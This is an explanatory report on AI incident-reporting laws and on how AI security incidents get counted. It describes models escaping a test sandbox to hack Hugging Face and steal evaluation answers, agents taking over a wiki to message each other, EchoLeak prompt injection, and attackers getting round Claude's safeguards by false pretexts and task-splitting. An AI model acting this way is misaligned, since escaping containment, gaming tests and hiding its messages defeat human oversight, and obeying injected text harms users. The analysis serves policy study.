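The draft guidance applies a but-for test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if people would definitely or probably have been spared that particular harm without it. AIID editors ask a similar question about what the AI system did, but the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred if the system had run without the fault. The McHire leak would fail this test too, because Olivia did not malfunction.

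Two of the Commission's examples show how much "indirectly" covers. In one, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a doctor who relies on the analysis makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. In the other, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses them a loan. A person makes the final decision in both cases, but the AI's error still counts as a cause. The guidance excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, or by misuse that the provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

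Neither example would necessarily lead to a report. A refused loan could qualify only as a breach of fundamental rights, and the draft limits these to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". A lender probably has nothing to report if its model misjudges one applicant, but does if the model turns down whole neighbourhoods. A different limit applies to the misread scan, because software that analyses scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, and medical devices have their own reporting rules.

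The draft also sets thresholds for the other harms. An injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it permanently destroys patient records or requires rebuilding a power station.

### Events that go to other regulators

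EU law already requires incident reports in several fields. Article 73 avoids most double reporting by narrowing the AI Act duty in those fields to harm (c), the breach of fundamental-rights obligations. It does this for medical devices, and for certain other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. According to the draft guidance, the equivalent rules include:

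- the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, for infrastructure such as electricity and water
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act, for financial firms

If an AI system controlling a power grid malfunctions and destroys a substation, the power company reports this under the cybersecurity and resilience rules. The AI Act's reporting duty applies only if the malfunction also violates rights, as in the Commission's example of a system that saves electricity by systematically cutting off low-income areas. AI Act statistics would therefore leave out the destroyed substation.

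The draft seems to make this exemption wider than Article 73 does, because it exempts the whole infrastructure category and not just providers that have equivalent duties themselves. The duty to report a blackout may fall on the power company rather than on the firm that sold it the AI. In that case, the firm that knows most about the fault might not have to report it to anyone.

Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships, because the EU considers their existing safety rules sufficient. But makers of AI for lifts or toys may have to report the same incident twice. The Commission has promised to explain how the AI Act's reporting duty interacts with product rules and with the duty to report personal data breaches.

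This division of labour makes sense for regulators, because a medical-device authority knows more about scanners than an AI authority does. But it is bad for statistics, because anyone who wanted a total for the EU would have to combine records from several regimes. If a regime's reporting form had no question about AI, its records wouldn't show AI's role, just as Verizon's breach records don't.

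### When the EU duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

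- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

It is less clear whether Article 73 has started to apply. Its published text still gives 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another legal briefing, explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on that day. The two sets of dates would be consistent if Article 73 is formally in force but has nothing to apply to until the high-risk rules start. In that case, 2028 is the first year in which its figures could be very informative.

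The European Commission's guidance isn't final, so the 5% threshold and the large-scale condition could change. The AI Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but even the draft came out after that date. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the Commission's website still shows only the draft. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

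### The duty for the most capable models

A separate duty already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Article 55 requires their providers to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but doesn't set a number of days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

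Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, and a model is only part of a system. The draft guidance therefore refers providers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code's deadlines include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category adds incidents to the count, because Article 3(49)'s list of harms does not include serious security breaches involving the model. This category presumably covers the theft of a model, even if nobody gets hurt.

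In November 2025 the Commission added a reporting template with guidance on what to include. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies less reluctant to report, although the report may still give the AI Office reasons to investigate.

The Article 55 reporting duty has an important gap before a model's release. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and that the duty relates to market access. Developers often test their most capable models internally first, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. An accident with such a model could cause damage outside the company without clearly triggering the duty.

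### California's four critical safety incidents

SB 53 covers a much smaller group of companies than Article 73, and mostly much worse events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

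| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

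A catastrophic risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

The injury requirement makes least sense for stolen weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief might use the weights to hurt somebody months after copying them, and the developer might never connect the injury to the theft. The theft would become reportable only after the injury, when a warning could no longer prevent it.

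According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its chapter on whistleblowers also includes a theft of weights that leads only to property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects, not what a company must report.

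Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES's reporting form needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports. The financial penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

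### Testing the California definition

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was the first prominent case to test these categories. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their safety filters. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment without internet access, but they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the evaluation's answers.

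California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold, as GovAI reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why this reading is plausible. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. That category has three conditions:

- **Deception of the developer.** The models used stolen answers on OpenAI's own test, but public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide this.
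- **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing attack skills, but apparently not whether its models would attack a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was a long way from the mass casualties that the law has in mind.

The OECD's public database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), nevertheless classifies the breach as an incident, and the AI Incident Database also has an entry for it.

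The breach changed some minds about the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that narrowing it had been a mistake (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but argued after the breach that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). A company that has already disclosed its own incident may benefit from a rule that requires its competitors to disclose theirs.

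### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought much of it into line with California's law, and Arnold and Llerena found that both states' laws and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically. The four categories in the table above, and the harm they require, therefore also apply in New York.

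New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York also requires a report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires one only when an incident definitely has (City & State New York, 2025). For the same events, New York may therefore receive more reports than California, including some false alarms. If a developer reasonably believes that a model has evaded its monitoring but needs a month to be sure, it would have to tell New York weeks before California.

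Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, lists the same four required items as in California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### What companies and regulators have published

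California's reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Cal OES must produce an anonymised annual summary of them for the legislature and governor from 1 January 2027. The state's page for submitting reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, showed no figures in August 2026. New York has no mandatory reports yet because its law has not taken effect.

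In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI's agents had taken it over for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used it to message each other. The spokesperson did not say when the report arrived or which rule it came under. OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe this disclosure in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and argue that the breach was reportable, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

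These rules are hard to apply to strange behaviour that harms nobody, as in the wiki case. The agents apparently stole nothing, and TNW notes that such a case has no obvious reporting deadline. Outside researchers found the activity, not OpenAI or the AI Office, and a duty to report does little until the company notices a problem.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. This suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give it a reliable count.

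### Which events each law admits

The table applies the texts to six invented events. The answers under the EU's rules for the most capable models are the least certain, because they depend heavily on the code of practice and on whether the model has been released.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system rejects women on a large scale | Yes | Possibly, if it uses such a model | No |
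| A diagnostic tool misreads a scan and the patient dies | No, medical-device rules apply | Possibly, if it uses such a model | No |
| A driver-assistance system causes a fatal crash | No, vehicle rules apply | Unlikely | No |
| A fraudster uses a deepfake to steal $20 million | No | Unclear | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No | Probably | No |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring | No | Unclear | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

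Article 73 mainly covers model failures, but leaves many of the deadliest to other regulators. The two state laws exclude nearly all everyday failures, including car crashes, which US regulators track through separate reports. The laws cover almost no ordinary misuse. That may be reasonable, since the police already deal with fraud, but deepfakes account for more AIID incidents than several other kinds of AI combined. The number of incidents reported under these laws and the number in the AIID could therefore move in opposite directions even if both were correct.

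California's "single incident" condition can also hide very large totals. Suppose that a frontier model, acting without human oversight, commits 2,000 separate thefts:

- Total loss: 2,000 × $1 million = $2 billion
- Largest single loss: $1 million
- Reportable incidents: 0

If the state treated the thefts as one campaign, it would count one incident. Splitting a campaign into separate incidents can reduce the count to zero under the state's reporting law, whereas it raises the count in the AIID.

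Events that kill more than 50 people are hard to hide, so zero reports of them in California's first summary would be good evidence that none had happened. That absence would not be evidence about fraud, discrimination, stolen model weights or injuries from bad advice. The EU's Article 73 count will stay near zero until the high-risk rules apply, however many incidents occur before then.

Adding up the jurisdictions' figures would count some events more than once, because a developer could have to report the same event to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. California's summaries will be anonymous, so outsiders would struggle to remove the duplicates.

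### The case for narrow and wide triggers

According to the Commission's draft, limiting reports to serious incidents has an important "filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. A small office that had to read 5,000 reports of minor errors might overlook one about a stolen model. Vague wording makes the problem worse, since cautious companies will report anything that might qualify. Industry has widely criticised the terms in the AI Act's definition as vague (DLA Piper, 2025).

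A wide trigger can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every worrying test result creates paperwork and legal risk, companies can most easily avoid both by testing less. Arnold and Llerena want wider reporting but take this objection seriously. They suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't skip them, and anonymous or combined reports for less serious events.

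Some advocates of a wide reporting trigger argue mainly that a narrow one requires knowledge nobody has at the start. A developer can't tell whether an event showed materially increased catastrophic risk until it has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would require developers to report stolen models and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

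Both laws are also supposed to provide early warning. The Commission's draft lists this as the first aim of Article 73, but providers report only after serious harm has occurred. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A reporting trigger that mostly requires deaths or injuries is a poor way to gather that information, because the public would usually hear about the worst cases anyway.

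The EU's cybersecurity rules show that a reporting law can cover incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. Companies must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Power companies therefore already report some near misses involving ordinary software, while the AI Act doesn't require providers to report near misses involving AI.

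The burden argument is fairly weak in California, where a report can be a few sentences long. The filtering argument is stronger, but an agency can filter reports after it receives them. It could ask for immediate notice of stolen models and loss of control, and collect less urgent events in a periodic report, as Arnold and Llerena propose. If each report also recorded whether anyone was harmed, statisticians could count the serious cases separately, but they can't recover near misses that no company had to report.

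## A stolen-token attack and an unexploited AI flaw

AI reporting laws mostly apply after serious harm, whereas computer-security registers also list flaws that nobody has exploited. A count of "AI security incidents" can draw on both kinds of record, so it may combine cases with little in common, such as two from 2025. In the Salesloft Drift theft, an attacker copied data from many companies through an AI chat product without, as far as anyone knows, exploiting an AI-specific weakness. EchoLeak was an AI-specific flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer.

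### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies use to deal with customers. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought it in 2024. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Each connection relies on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password. Anyone who steals the token can read whatever it allowed Drift to read.

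Two accounts describe the theft. One is Salesloft's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. The other is by investigators at Google and Mandiant: Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Together they give this sequence:

1. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code. The attacker downloaded files, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems.
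2. The attacker got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and stole the tokens for its customers' connections.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other systems.

Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted the passwords and keys. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August the investigators advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

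The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google told it of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but that only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September. The 22 is probably too low because it leaves out companies that kept quiet or had not finished checking, while the 700 may include organisations that lost nothing.

According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the investigators' account supports it, since none of the four steps depends on anything the chatbot wrote or decided. A meeting scheduler with the same connections would have held the same kind of tokens, so the theft fails the substitution test and AI was merely present. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. If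 the attacker used AI to do that, AI would be a tool in the theft, but Drift's own AI would still have played no part.

Whether anyone counts the theft as an AI event may depend on how a writer described the product. The Hacker News called Drift an AI chat agent, while Larsen and colleagues called it a third-party application. Software that searches for "AI" would find the news story and could miss the investigators' report.

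### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found that reading text from an outsider could cause Copilot to disclose private data without the user clicking anything. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. The fix was in place by 11 June, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about attacks of this kind.

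The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the email that the user wants summarised all reach the language model as text, so the model can mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, explains that the model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious.

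Ordinary software has a similar problem, in which a program mistakes something a user typed for a command, but programmers can usually prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. Nobody has an equally reliable way to do so inside a language model. Willison had already seen related attacks on a dozen products, and he argues that the danger arises whenever a system can read private data, read text from untrusted sources and send data out.

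EchoLeak passes the substitution test if we compare Copilot with ordinary software, because a conventional search tool could process the same email without following the instructions in it. The comparison with a person is less clear, since people also fall for deceptive emails.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of malicious use and that customers did not have to do anything (*Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, 2025). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also recorded exploitation as "none" in June 2025. An attack could still have happened in the months before the fix. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders largely depend on Microsoft to look for traces.

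### What a single category combines

| | Known harm | No known harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakness specific to AI** | An attacker manipulates a support chatbot into handing over an account | EchoLeak |
| **Ordinary weakness or theft** | Salesloft Drift | A researcher finds that an AI company's server lets anyone read its files |

A category called "AI security incident" could include all four cells. The Drift attack involved no known AI weakness, and no one is known to have exploited the AI flaw EchoLeak. Drift's customers had to revoke tokens, change passwords and search their records for exposed keys, while Microsoft fixed EchoLeak itself. A filter for malicious instructions might have helped against EchoLeak but would not have protected Drift's customers.

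The unit of counting makes the mixture even harder to interpret. Suppose that a report covers only these two events and gives the share of "AI security incidents" that involved a weakness specific to AI:

- Counting events: 1 of 2 = 50%
- Counting each company that confirmed an impact, plus EchoLeak: 1 of 23 = 4%
- Counting each potentially affected organisation, plus EchoLeak: 1 of 701 = 0.1%

None of these percentages estimates how common prompt injection is.

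### What the security registers count

Security specialists have long kept flaws, types of weakness, severity and attacks in separate schemes. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs or helps to run most of them:

| Scheme | What one entry describes | Does it count victims? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One flaw in a product | No |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of weakness | No |
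| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | The severity of one flaw | No |
| ATLAS | A technique for attacking AI systems | No, though it also has case studies |
| ATLAS's AI Incident Sharing | An attack or accident that an organisation reports | Possibly, but members share the reports privately |

In the CVE system, software companies and other authorised organisations assign a number to each flaw. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. Salesloft reports no flaw in its product, so the Drift theft apparently has nothing to number. A count of CVE numbers would therefore include EchoLeak, which has no known victims, and omit the Drift theft, which may have affected hundreds of companies.

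Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Converted into approximate numbers, the results are:

- Relevant to AI in any way: 1.57%, or 2,010 records
- Conventional flaws in the software that people build AI products with: 1.05%, or 1,340 records
- Flaws that expose AI to attacks specific to it: 0.52%, or 670 records

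"AI vulnerabilities" could therefore mean 2,010 flaws or 670. The smaller figure is probably less reliable, because CVE descriptions can be very short. EchoLeak's is one sentence long, and Maugeri recommends more detailed records. Security vendors can use the term much more broadly. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* criticises Wallarm for reporting more than 400 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024 by counting almost any flaw close to an API. Fluency is a vendor too, but the criticism is fair if many of those flaws involved no model.

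**CWE.** This list lets people group flaws by cause. It has four entries specific to AI. One covers altered images or sounds that fool a recognition system, and three more recent entries cover generative AI:

- Prompt injection (CWE-1427), added in 2024
- Failure to check a model's output (CWE-1426), also added in 2024
- Settings that make a model's output too unreliable (CWE-1434), added in September 2025

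EchoLeak's record doesn't use the entry for prompt injection, where the flaw would seem to belong. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed it under command injection (CWE-77). The current record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, uses a still broader entry for injection of any kind (CWE-74). A researcher who relied on the 29 flaws that the CIRCL page lists under prompt injection would miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known cases.

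This may not be a mistake. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, a different entry may fit better when the malicious text comes from a third party rather than the system's user. The distinction is reasonable for an engineer looking for the root cause, but it spreads similar attacks across several entries.

**CVSS.** Microsoft and NIST both scored EchoLeak, and reached different results. They agreed on how easy an attack would be but not on its consequences:

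- NIST: 3.6 for impact + 3.9 for ease of attack = 7.5 ("high")
- Microsoft: (4.7 for impact + 3.9 for ease of attack) × 1.08 = 9.3 ("critical")

The extra weight of 1.08 applies because Microsoft judged that an attack could affect more than Copilot itself. Microsoft also assumed that an attacker could alter some data, while NIST assumed read access only. A chart of "critical AI flaws" would include EchoLeak under Microsoft's score but not under NIST's.

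CVSS also fits AI models poorly because a model doesn't respond the same way every time. An attacker may need one attempt or 50, but the CVSS version used for EchoLeak has only two values for attack complexity, low and high. The actual damage would also depend on which documents each customer let Copilot read.

GCVE's data includes an automated forecast of the chance that a flaw will be exploited, which a CVSS base score doesn't estimate. In November 2026 the forecast put EchoLeak's chance at about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 17 months earlier, so the forecast apparently doesn't account for fixes of that kind.

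MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes what attackers do to AI systems, such as poisoning training data or stealing a model. Its case studies include researchers' exercises as well as real attacks, so their number is not a count of incidents. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, which started in 2024, comes closer to such a count. Organisations can submit anonymised reports about their AI systems and learn from other members' reports. Because the reports are private, outsiders can't use them to work out how common attacks on AI systems are.

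### Model weaknesses that fit badly

A CVE record works best for software that customers install. The record lists the affected versions, so a company can check whether it runs one of them. EchoLeak's record has a dash in place of a version number because Copilot is a hosted service that Microsoft updates for everyone.

Companies differ in whether they assign CVE numbers to such flaws. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak even though it fixed the flaw itself. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers. Its policy also excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards, and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. If researchers had found the same flaw in ChatGPT, there might be no CVE record of it. Differences between the two companies' CVE totals therefore partly reflect their policies, and the company that discloses more would look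 less safe.

Specialists also disagree about whether some of these weaknesses are vulnerabilities. In January 2025 a working group of the CVE programme asked its members which AI cases should get a CVE number, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to CVE Board minutes. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI. It emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board (2025)).

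NVIDIA similarly argues that when attackers copy a model by sending it many queries, the model works normally and the fault lies with an application that allows unlimited queries or reveals too much in its answers. This is persuasive for copying, because the application's owner can limit the queries, but less so for prompt injection. There, the application can reduce the damage, but the attack is possible because the model mistakes injected text for instructions.

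In *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, Keller argues that the lack of an agreed standard for AI vulnerabilities leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs. Palo Alto Networks, in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, calls for trusted programmes such as CVE to incorporate new AI standards. Both companies would benefit if customers worried more about AI security, but the difference between Microsoft's and OpenAI's practices suggests the problem is real.

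### What changed in 2026

On 30 April, version 4.20 of the CWE list grouped AI-related weaknesses for the first time. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* covers 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses. Only the four described above are specific to AI. The other 13 are ordinary weaknesses, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something.

The new groups are useful for browsing but poor for counting. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* repeats three of the four AI-specific entries, so adding the two groups' totals gives 20 weaknesses when there are only 17. MITRE also forbids assigning real flaws to either group. It acknowledges in a note to *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that separating attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them is still difficult, and that many reported AI vulnerabilities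 result from common software faults.

Version 5.0 followed on 28 October. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), entries can now record the phase of an AI system's development in which a weakness arises and show that two weaknesses overlap. This should help people distinguish training problems from problems in the surrounding software, but only if they fill in the records consistently.

By contrast, since April NIST's National Vulnerability Database has added details such as severity scores only to CVE records for the flaws it considers most critical. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Fewer flaws will therefore get a second severity score, such as the 7.5 that EchoLeak received after an initial 9.3.

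AI is also adding to the total by finding flaws in ordinary software. Researchers and companies reported an average of 174 CVEs a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). However, the growth began before the most capable AI tools for finding flaws appeared. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover. It would initially run for six months, with a person checking each finding. An old bug in a printer driver could then appear in a chart of "AI vulnerabilities" only because AI found it.

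More records don't necessarily mean more danger. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, the security researcher Jerry Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws, and that exploitation and repairs are better measures of risk than the number of named flaws. Other speakers described a widening gap between the number of disclosed flaws and the far smaller number that attackers use.

### The case for logging ordinary attacks on AI products

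The Drift theft is still worth recording as an AI event. One intruder reached so many organisations because each had connected Drift to its own records. Companies give AI products access to email, documents and customer data because a chatbot that can't read them is much less useful. As more companies do this, their suppliers will probably hold more tokens, and an ordinary theft from a supplier will do more damage. Many of the attacks on AI in IBM's 2026 survey also came through surrounding systems.

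Permissions also limited what an attacker could take in both cases. The Drift thief could take only what the tokens unlocked, and an attacker using EchoLeak could have taken only what Copilot was able to read. Limiting an AI product's access would reduce the potential damage from both, even though only EchoLeak involved a weakness in AI. MITRE's list reflects this overlap by giving "excessive agency", a term for AI systems with more power than they need, as another name for the older weakness of running software with unnecessary privileges.

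The objection is that plenty of software without AI holds the same kinds of tokens. If permissions are what matter, a register should record permissions, not whether the product contains a chatbot. A separate AI category is justified only if AI products tend to have broader access than comparable software, which none of the security registers measures. Somebody could test this by comparing the permissions that AI and non-AI products request in the same marketplace, such as Salesforce's.

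Until then, a register could include both events, with separate fields for whether the weakness was specific to AI, whether anyone was harmed, and what the product had permission to do. A company deciding how much data to give a chatbot could then look up the Drift theft, while a researcher measuring prompt injection could leave it out.

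## The espionage campaign that used Claude

In the Drift and EchoLeak cases, the victims had chosen to use the AI product involved. Attackers can also bring their own AI. The best-known example is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The victims suffered a cyberattack, the attackers misused a model, and the model's safeguards failed.

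### What Anthropic reported

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Record reported that the group breached several of the 30, but CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30, which is six times the confirmed number if "a handful" means five.

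The attackers chose the targets and built a framework that handed out tasks to several copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. It stopped for approval before moving from scouting to attack and before the final theft of data. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion.

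Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the "tactical" work to Claude, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't explain how it combined these into a percentage, and other ways of measuring give different answers. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to 10 minutes:

- Shortest times: 2 ÷ (60 + 2) = 3% of the working time was human
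- Longest times: 10 ÷ (240 + 10) = 4% of the working time was human

Claude did about 96% of the work in this example, measured by time. Humans made close to 100% of the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. No human hacker could match even the corrected pace, but ordinary scanning software can, so speed alone doesn't show that an AI was making decisions.

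### What outsiders questioned

Critics mainly complained that nobody could check Anthropic's account. The Stack quoted a security consultant who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could search for in their own systems. A columnist for SC Media noted that disclosures of state espionage typically come with statements from governments and victims and analysis by independent researchers.

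Others thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* concluded that the attack "wasn't quite autonomous", which seems fair given the human approvals. Claude also invented findings, including credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Some researchers cited the low success rate as a reason to doubt that AI agents could do so much of an attack. But a low success rate is weak evidence about who did the work, because it only shows that the method often failed.

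Doubts that Claude could do this kind of work look weaker now, because Anthropic described several more such campaigns in 2026 and published indicators of compromise for some of them. But the number of victims in 2025, the estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the link to China still depend almost entirely on Anthropic's account.

### The case for each label

"Cyberattack" is the label most useful to the victims. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools and got into at least one network through a flaw in a public-facing system. The victim has to fix the flaw, change its passwords and find out what was taken, whether or not the attacker used AI.

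Labeling the campaign "misuse" puts Anthropic in the record. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, which no victim could have done. The label also connects break-ins that would otherwise look unrelated, since each victim saw only the attack on itself.

The campaign could be called a "safeguard failure" because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. By McGregor's reasoning, this makes the campaign a security incident for Anthropic too.

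Anthropic improved its detection after the campaign, so it evidently thought there was something to fix. Some deception will always succeed, though, because security firms do hire people to attack their clients' systems, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to them.

The attackers were abusing the system, so the failure of its safeguards was not a model failure. Claude also invented credentials, which was closer to a model failure but mainly inconvenienced the attackers.

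The substitution test is less conclusive. A skilled team could have carried out any single break-in without Claude, but probably not so many at once with so little human work. AI therefore clearly made a difference to the campaign, but it is less clear that it made a difference to any one victim.

All three labels are correct, and a database that had to pick one would lose information that somebody needs. They also have different natural units:

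| Label | What to count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Organisations breached | A handful |
| Misuse | Campaigns | 1 |
| Safeguard failure | Ways of deceiving the model | 2 |

The simplest solution is to give the campaign one record with all three labels and link it to a separate record for each breach. Adding up the labels would count one campaign as three incidents.

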